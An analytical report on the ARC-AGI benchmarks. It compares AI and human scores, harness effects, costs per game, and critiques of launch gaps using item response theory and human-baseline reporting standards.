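The designers had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI, even in games that AI could finish. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline represents a typical successful tester, so these figures don't show whether Astra also beat the best ones.

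RHAE barely reflects the size of this lead. On a level with a baseline of 20 moves, a player gets the same maximum score for using 18 moves or 10. Two models could both score 100 percent even though one needs nearly twice as many moves as the other.

Astra did surpass human parity by this measure, as ARC Prize concludes, but the human testers had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games and limited their time, so it was often quicker to try something than to think about it. A model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from thinking through moves that people would simply have tried. The comparison would be fairer if people were paid for using few moves and had more time.

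The designers now see models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people, with little in between. One of Lencevicius's results fits this pattern. With the Provider Adapter, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 14.29 percent on r11l, a game with six levels. That is 3/21, exactly the score for completing the first two levels at full efficiency and none of the other four.

The only public game that all ten San Francisco testers finished was r11l. The same model scored 100 percent on ft09 and sb26, which fewer than half of the testers finished. A single run of each game isn't much evidence, but the games that are easy for people don't seem to be the easy ones for this model.

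### The notes Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize was particularly struck by the compact shorthand Astra developed in its notes to keep track of a game's objects, rules and plans. In s5i5, the player adjusts the lengths and rotation of coloured mechanisms, and Astra recorded the state of the last level as "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". L8 is the level, q2 is a rotation, and the entries after "Lengths" give the length of each coloured mechanism. It wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Astra also listed the screen coordinates of the controls so it could turn a plan directly into clicks. In wa30, it wrote down the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced.

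Other models also took notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and denser. A player needs to know a game's rules to write a plan like the one in Astra's notes for s5i5, which suggests that the model was not just trying moves until something worked. Only four of 11 human testers finished s5i5.

Astra turned such notes into software when it had code tools. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model search a complete log of its game and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the real screen. ARC Prize treats these runs as results for the model and its tools together.

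Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he was impressed. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's notes as vindication. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he suspects that Astra does best where answers can be checked. Games that announce when a level is complete fit that description, so a high score on more of them wouldn't address his concern.

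### Scores in December

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. The table gives the scores Faisal reports alongside Astra's September scores. Faisal gives no Provider Adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

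GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. The gain from 99.9 to 100 percent is about a twentieth of one game, too little to show that the new model is better.

The public games no longer separate the leading models either. In November, Lehmann and colleagues ran several of them in their own agent, without the game simulation it normally builds. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 all finished all 25 games and scored 100 percent, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol finished 24 and scored 97.09 percent. The three perfect runs each took between 7,074 and 8,357 moves, while the human baselines for just 15 of those games add up to 10,253 moves.

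The models still score differently on the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points. Some of that lead may come from better note-taking rather than better understanding of the games, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points higher when it has its usual memory.

Even the Standard scores are high compared with the average human tester's. OpenAI estimated in July that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. All four models in the table scored higher than that on the semi-private games, though Gemini 4 Argon did so by less than two points and only with the Standard harness. If the semi-private games are harder for people, the average tester would score lower on them and the models' lead would be larger.

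Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56 percent, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the Standard harness. Competitors can't use commercial models, but they write their own harnesses, which probably accounts for much of Tufa Labs' result. The best entry in the 2025 preview scored 12.58 percent, on different games and with an earlier version of the score. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

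Frieder describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, a separate ranking from the one Tufa Labs won. His system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents test ideas about a game a few moves at a time, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. They can reread these files after the model loses the conversation in which it wrote them, which solves the problem Lencevicius identified.

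According to Lencevicius, all three winners of the contest's second interim prize round built on the same published harness, the Duck. It carries a structured note from turn to turn, with sections on the game world, the goal, the effects of actions and open questions. One competitor added components to a Duck-based harness one at a time and found that almost none improved the score.

### What a game costs

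People are still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers at least $115 per session and says they tried about nine games each, or $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or $342 for each of the 55 games, about 27 times the human cost per game. The cheapest runs cost $315 per game with the Provider Adapter and $475 with the Standard harness.

But Astra finished nearly every game and people finished fewer than half, so the cost per finished game is a better comparison. At the 42 to 45 percent completion rate for the public games, and with the $5 bonus, a finished game cost ARC Prize about $33 to $35. The average of nine games per session may be too high for this purpose. The released data has 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or about six each, perhaps because ARC Prize left out very short attempts. At six games per session, a finished game would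 have cost roughly $50. Astra therefore cost about seven to ten times as much as people per finished game.

ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the energy a human brain uses, which it considers a closer equivalent to the cost of AI than a tester's pay. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that measure the gap is far wider, with Astra costing about half a million times as much. But the price of a model also covers chips, staff and profit. A fair comparison would use the cost of Astra's electricity alone, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much the model used.

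Astra's worst runs were also among its most expensive, partly because a model that doesn't understand a game makes more moves, and every move is another paid request. Dropping old turns also makes each request more expensive. Providers charge much less for text they have just processed, as long as the beginning of the conversation hasn't changed. Deleting the oldest turn changes the beginning, so most of the discount is lost. In Lencevicius's artificial tasks, the harness that dropped old turns used 10 to 16 percent fewer tokens than one that kept everything, but cost about three to four times as much.

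Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and 60 percent less for repeated input. If the new model used the same number of tokens, a run like the September one would cost between $137 and $274 per game, depending on how much of the input was repeated. On ARC-AGI-2, models were already cheaper than people by the summer of 2026.

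### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and again in September, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have a narrow format, and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. The same move in the same situation always has the same result. Most things people learn to do are messier, and often nobody can say exactly when someone has succeeded.

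Marcus disputed claims by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about Astra being AGI. He agrees with ARC Prize that the result is impressive but doesn't prove AGI, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which no model had done by December. This is the weaker of its two reasons, because people get to use their usual memory when they play.

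The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was looking at how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

The organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They cite the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They believe these successes draw on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. But a proof that mathematicians had sought for over 150 years may well have needed new ideas too, so the new test will need a definition of invention that distinguishes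 it from exhaustive search.

ARC Prize has announced a date and a theme for ARC-AGI-4, but no plan for testing it on people. The method it used for the last two versions may not transfer easily. The two-solver rule works because a grid is either right or wrong and a game is either won or not. An invention can be good in many ways, and judging whether it is new requires knowledge of what already exists, which the earlier tests deliberately avoided requiring. If few members of the public can invent something in a 90-minute session, the designers will have to give people more time, recruit specialists, or accept a human score far below 100 percent.

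## Hard test or poorly matched test: what the three launch gaps can and cannot show

The gap between human and AI scores at launch grew with each version of ARC-AGI if human performance is measured by panel solvability, but rose and then fell if it is measured by the average person's score.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
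| Best AI score at launch | 20% | 4% (estimate) | 0.37% |
| Panel solvability | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average human score | 64.2% | 60% | 48% (estimate) |
| Gap to the panel, in points | 80 | 96 | 99.6 |
| Gap to the average person, in points | 44 | 56 | 48 |
| AI passed the average person after | 61 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| AI matched the panel after | not by July 2026 (97.5%) | not by November 2026 (95.8%) | 5 months |

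The last entry for ARC-AGI-3 is calculated from GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Matching the panel means finishing every game. Over 55 games, Astra missed less than a tenth of one game's score in total. Failing only the last level of a ten-level game would have lost it 18 percent of that game's score, so it must have finished them all. The 97.5 percent for ARC-AGI-1 is the score ARC Prize lists for Claude Opus 5.

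The table is only a rough guide, because its rows mix different tasks and measures. ARC-AGI-1 had no AI score on its release day, so the 20 percent comes from the 2020 contest. That score is for hidden tasks, while the human average is for public ones and allows three attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI estimated the human average on the public games, while the AI score comes from hidden games and a formula that the foundation has since changed. The Decoder warned at the launch that ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be compared with those of the earlier versions. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are the most comparable, since both are for the semi-private tasks with two attempts, but the human average is uncertain. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a later version of the LessWrong post, puts it at 53 percent or lower. At 53 percent, the gaps between AI and the average person would be 44, 49 and 48 points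 for the three versions, which shows little sign of a trend.

The growth in the gap to the panel also depends on the kind of AI system, and the gap doesn't grow steadily for either general-purpose models or purpose-built programs. A program written for these puzzles scored the 20 percent in the first column, while a general-purpose model scored the 0.37 percent in the last. OpenAI's language model of 2020 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so the gap for general-purpose models started at 100 points and has stayed close to that at each launch. For purpose-built contest programs, the gap was 80 points in 2020, 97 in March 2025 and 87 in the ARC-AGI-3 preview, which used different games and an earlier version of the score.

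A different comparison makes the gap seem to widen much more. Vahdati and colleagues list gaps of 9.5 points for ARC-AGI-1, 46 to 76 for ARC-AGI-2 and 87 for the ARC-AGI-3 preview, and call this a "dramatic widening". But developers had worked on the first test for six years and the second for nine months, while the third had been open for one month. Newer tests will nearly always look harder in such a comparison. Vahdati and colleagues also inferred "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization" from the drop between versions. That inference was a poor guide to later results, since GPT-6 scored 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2 seven months after their survey's cut-off date of February 2026.

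### The designers' case

The designers want a wide gap at launch, and they don't present it as the total distance between people and machines. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AI, which is "definitionally a moving target". The organisation also uses a practical definition of AGI, explained in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, under which AGI has arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can solve and AI can't. A version on which AI already did well wouldn't help find such problems, so each new version has to test for what AI still can't do.

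ARC-AGI-1 is the best evidence that the method works. Chollet published it in 2019, before large language models became the main approach to AI, so he can't have picked tasks to exploit their weaknesses. Scaling these models up barely raised their scores, which jumped only when models began to reason at length before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that don't do this still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although they knew far more than the models of 2020. The puzzles therefore tested something that more knowledge didn't provide. The foundation argues that the same advance in reasoning later made coding agents useful.

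The missing ability is harder to identify exactly. The ARChitects reached 53.5 percent in 2024 with a model that adjusted its weights to each puzzle and didn't reason in words. The foundation describes both this method and reasoning in words as adapting to a task during the test, which is probably right but broad.

The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-2 because its own designers suspect that models got some of their points by practising on similar puzzles. The case is stronger for ARC-AGI-3 than critics of the harness rules might expect, because the two OpenAI models tested in July and September scored 7.8 and 62.7 percent in the same minimal harness, so something about the models must have changed.

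A rising score can't show which ability a system has gained. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that even a comparison with human efficiency doesn't show what a system has learned or whether it can reuse it. They propose changing tasks in controlled ways and checking whether the solver's behaviour changes to match. In the puzzle where one coloured cell fills the grid, a tester could change the colours and the starting corner, which should make no difference to a solver that has understood the rule. The tester could then change the examples so that the cell fills only its own row, and the answer should change accordingly. In a game, the tester could introduce evidence that contradicts what the player has worked out, and see whether the player revises that belief or just tries more moves. If the designers ran such tests on each new generation of models, they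 would have much better evidence that the models had gained the intended ability.

### Tasks chosen because machines fail them

Critics reply that a wide gap is unavoidable when designers keep tasks that people pass and current AI fails. momom2 called the contrast between 100 percent and under 1 percent "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses of the same data until one gives the desired result. ARC Prize says in the ARC-AGI-2 launch announcement that it chose and wrote tasks with the failures of AI systems in mind.

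An invented example shows how large a gap this can create between solvers who are equally good overall. Suppose there are 1,000 puzzles of two kinds. On 500 of them, a person has an 80 percent chance of success and an AI system has a 20 percent chance. On the other 500, the chances are reversed. Both solve half of the puzzles on average. A designer keeps every puzzle that at least two of ten people solve and the AI fails. About 400 of the first kind and 62 of the second remain. On these 462 puzzles, panel solvability is 100 percent, a new person would average 72 percent, and the AI has scored zero. The designer could also make the AI appear far ahead by selecting in the other direction.

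The example also gives a way to check what kind of selection took place. Suppose a second AI system has the same chances on each kind of puzzle but fails different ones. It would score 28 percent on the 462 puzzles without being any better than the first. If the ARC-AGI designers had merely collected the mistakes of particular models, the next models should have shown a similar rebound. There was no such rebound, so the designers had found weaknesses that the models shared. In May 2025, o3 and o4-mini scored 3.0 and 2.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and a year later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored under half a percent on ARC-AGI-3.

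A weakness that models share can still be narrow. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI. It had also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial video game released after the model's training data ended. Slay the Spire 2 isn't a fair substitute for a game without instructions, because it explains its cards in text, Sol presumably knew about the game it follows, and Sol played with Codex's memory and tools. But a reader who saw only the 7.8 percent would have badly underestimated how well Sol could learn a new game.

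The practical definition of AGI has a related problem, because "problems that humans can do" is ambiguous. ARC Prize said in the Scientific American interview that "the average human can do these tasks", but in 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, most testers failed to finish. If the definition means an average person, those games don't belong in the residual gap. If it means anyone at all, the gap will stay open as long as one talented person can do something that machines can't.

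The speed at which the launch gaps closed counts against using their size to measure how far AI had to go. ARC-AGI-3 had the widest gap, so by that measure it should have lasted longest, but it lasted the shortest time. AI gained on the average person by 0.7 points a month on ARC-AGI-1, 5 on ARC-AGI-2 and nearly 10 on ARC-AGI-3, so faster AI progress could fully explain the result only if progress had sped up thirteenfold. Some of that acceleration is probably real, given how much money and effort went into AI over these years, but we can't tell how much from three versions with different formats.

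The same record shows that each gap persisted for a while as developers released new models they expected to be better, and that general-purpose models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. So a wide gap at launch was decent evidence that the models of the time shared a weakness, but it was almost no help in predicting how long that weakness would last.

The designers could partly answer the critics by publishing AI scores on every candidate task that people passed, before anyone removes or rewrites tasks with AI in mind. The scores would still depend on which tasks the designers chose to write. But if AI failed 90 percent of the candidates for one version and 30 percent of those for the next, that would suggest that AI's weaknesses were becoming harder to find. The launch gap can't show this because it is close to 100 points either way.

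### What a score near zero hides

Scores on all three versions stay flat for long stretches, then rise rapidly. If the designers are right, scores should stay low until developers supply the missing ability, which would produce this pattern. But a test that is simply too hard for its subjects produces the same pattern. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, the test can't rank them or register improvement, which psychologists call a floor effect.

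Anthropic's Opus 4.6 officially scored 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18 percent, about a third as much, in ARC Prize's later test. A few lucky opening levels could account for the whole difference, so these scores are a poor basis for ranking the two models.

A score of zero is also imprecise. A system that fails all 120 tasks in an ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.5 percent, because at that rate it would have roughly a one in twenty chance of failing every task.

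A solver can also improve for a long time before its score shows it. Suppose a puzzle has five interacting rules and a solver must get all of them right. If it has an independent 30 percent chance of getting each rule right, it solves 0.2 percent of such puzzles. Raising that chance to 50 percent increases the score to only 3 percent, which Chollet and colleagues would not treat as meaningful. An equal improvement, from 70 to 90 percent, raises the score from 17 to 59 percent. Someone watching only the scores would conclude that a long stall had ended in a breakthrough, even if the solver had improved at a constant rate.

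ARC-AGI-3 has this property by design, because players must complete levels in order and later levels carry more weight. Opus 4.7 discovered two of the actions it needed in the game cd82, but its score for that game was the same as if it had learned nothing.

The two-solver rule fixes the human figure, panel solvability, at 100 percent. Because machines score near zero, the gap has to be close to 100 points, regardless of how far apart people and machines really are.

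### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing and scoring tests such as school examinations, makes this point more precise. It places solvers and tasks on the same scale, and the chance of success depends on how far the solver's ability is above or below the task's difficulty. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

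A solver whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Suppose the average person has an ability of 0, AI system A has an ability of −4, and AI system B has an ability of −6.

| Solver | Ability | Chance on a task of difficulty 0 | Chance on a task of difficulty −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0 | 50% | 98% |
| System A | −4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| System B | −6 | 0.2% | 12% |

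B is 1.5 times as far behind the average person as A is, but on tasks of difficulty 0, A trails the person by 48.2 points and B by 49.8. A system at −20 would trail by 50. On a test this hard, the gap in points therefore barely depends on how far behind the machine is.

Such a test doesn't reliably rank the two systems either. With 120 tasks of difficulty 0, A would solve about two and B usually none, but B would tie or beat A about one time in five. If the tasks had difficulty −4 instead, A would solve about 60 and B about 14, leaving no doubt that A was better.

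The theory also gives a formula for how much a task reveals about a solver. If p is the chance of success, the information is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent. A task that a solver will almost certainly fail reveals very little, because the result is predictable. By this measure, 120 tasks of difficulty 0 provide as much information about A as eight or nine well-matched tasks would, and about as much about B as one. If a system fails every task, the theory can't give a finite estimate of its ability. Lower abilities always fit the results better, so the best estimate is minus infinity. Likewise, the best estimate for a panel that solves everything is plus infinity. A result of 100 percent against zero therefore shows which side is ahead, but not by how much.

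Whether a test is well matched therefore depends on who takes it and when. ARC-AGI-2, with a human average of about 60 percent, is close to ideal for measuring people, but at launch it was very poor for measuring AI. By December 2025, when leading systems scored between 31 and 54 percent, it suited them about as well as it suited people. A year later it was too easy for the best ones.

Chollet and colleagues wanted to avoid this. One of their goals for ARC-AGI-2 was a wider "signal bandwidth", with tasks across a range of difficulty so that the test could separate systems of different ability. But they defined difficulty by the share of people who solved a task. The tasks therefore ranged from easy to hard for people, while the seven AI systems in their technical report all scored between 0.9 and 3.0 percent. Adding some tasks that models at the time could solve about half the time would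 have spread out the AI scores, but it would also have made the launch gap smaller.

Using this theory for people and machines together is a problem because it assumes that a harder task is harder for everyone, and the scores on the first two versions show that this isn't so. The table converts the scores to odds (successes per failure) and shows how much the odds fell from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. If the two tests differed only in difficulty, then under the simple formula the odds should fall by the same factor for every solver.

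| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Odds fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.0% | 3.0% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 4 |
| Average person, two attempts | 60.2% | 60% | 1 |

The factor for o3 is imprecise, since 3 percent is only three or four tasks, and the two human averages come from studies with different pay and participants. But these problems are far too small to explain a range from 1 to 36. A more flexible version of the theory, in which scores rise faster with ability on one test than on another, could explain the differences between the AI systems but not the human scores. On a line through the results for o3 and Opus 4.6, a machine scoring 60 percent on ARC-AGI-1 would score about 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where people scored 60 percent.

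Test designers say that a task shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. School examiners usually review such questions for bias and often drop them. ARC Prize deliberately looks for such tasks. This is a sensible way to find out where machines differ from people, but the resulting scores don't measure how far machines are behind in general, just as an exam made up of biased questions wouldn't measure how far one group of students is behind another.

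### Other ways to set difficulty

How long a task takes people is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which tasks AI fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It took about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. It then calculated how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best model in early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

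A time horizon is easier to interpret than a gap in points, and it has no ceiling as long as the researchers can find longer tasks. It also avoids the floor, because METR included tasks that take people only a few seconds, and even quite old models could sometimes do those.

ARC-AGI shows the limits of this scale. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle took 2.3 minutes, so a model with a time horizon of 50 minutes should have solved most of them easily. But the best systems scored about 3 percent. The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI only among similar tasks, and a measure based on software tasks did not reveal a weakness that the puzzles exposed. This is a good reason to have a test like ARC-AGI, and further evidence that the launch gap reflected the kind of task more than the systems' general ability.

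The foundation has recorded how long people took over each game in its test, so it could report the length of game, in human time, that AI can finish in half of its attempts. In March 2026, that length would have been shorter than any game in the set, since the models finished none. To get a useful number, the designers would have had to add some much shorter and easier games.

Another approach combines scores from many existing benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) does this with a statistical model closely related to item response theory. The model estimates a single number for each AI system's capability, and two for each benchmark: its difficulty and how steeply scores rise with capability. No system has to take every test, because two tests can be linked through the systems that took both. The method still places a system that scores zero on ARC-AGI-3 on the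 capability scale, using its other results, and the estimate of the benchmark's difficulty becomes more reliable once later systems start to score on it.

This would have shown in March 2026 that the launch models differed in ability even though ARC-AGI-3 couldn't separate them. But a single capability number can't represent a test designed to find exceptions to it. Placing people on the scale would also be hard, because it requires comparable human scores on several benchmarks. In an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 52 had no human baseline.

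### How the human scores compare with published standards

Human baselines are often poorly documented. In the same audit, 49 benchmarks had a human baseline, but only one report stated a time limit for the participants. Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that such baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent before anyone uses them to call a model superhuman, and they published a checklist. Several other guidelines include similar recommendations.

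*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that researchers report how many people did each task and how their scores were combined, and release the individual results. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives up to 15 points for a human score, but only 10 if the benchmark doesn't explain how it was obtained. Under this scheme, a benchmark should also state whether the score describes average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, also calls for details of recruitment, pay, statistical uncertainty and any differences between the human and AI tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has the strictest criteria for participants. It recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under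 the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools.

| Standard | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 407, with two to ten per task | 458, 486 or about 500, depending on the document |
| Recruitment | General public, mostly in San Diego; few details | General public in San Francisco; few details |
| Representative sample | No | No |
| Pay | Stated | Stated |
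| Average human score | 60%, without the calculation | None from the foundation |
| Statistical uncertainty | Not stated | Not stated |
| Same conditions as AI | Two attempts each, but pictures for people and digits for AI | Same prompt, but different limits, display and memory |
| Individual results | Released | Released for the public games |

Human testing for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 was better than for most benchmarks. Hundreds of people took part in person, and ARC Prize describes the pay and procedure in detail. Under *BetterBench*, panel solvability would probably earn the full 15 points on both versions, while the 60 percent average for ARC-AGI-2 would earn 10. Neither study used a representative sample. ARC Prize says the ARC-AGI-3 participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, but it did not control for any one demographic. San Francisco has an unusually high share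 of technology workers, which could make its residents better at unfamiliar games than the average adult, though the ARC-AGI-2 study found no clear link between occupation and success.

The missing uncertainty is easy to estimate for the public games, where people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would put the rate between about 37 and 48 percent. The true range is wider because many attempts came from the same people and 54 were at a single game. An average RHAE for people would have a similar margin, so Gemini 4 Argon's lead of less than two points over the average tester, with the Standard harness, is too small to show a real difference.

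ARC Prize also says that people and AI received identical information in ARC-AGI-3. Both did get the same prompt and list of available actions, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for the same conditions overall, and other conditions differed. People had a time limit, models had a limit on moves, and the official harness at launch deleted the models' earlier reasoning.

The release of individual results has been the most useful item on these lists, because it lets other people recalculate a human score when they disagree with the official one. OpenAI could estimate a score of 48 percent for the average tester only because the foundation published move-by-move records of the public games. Nobody outside the foundation can do the same for the 110 hidden games, which determine the official scores.
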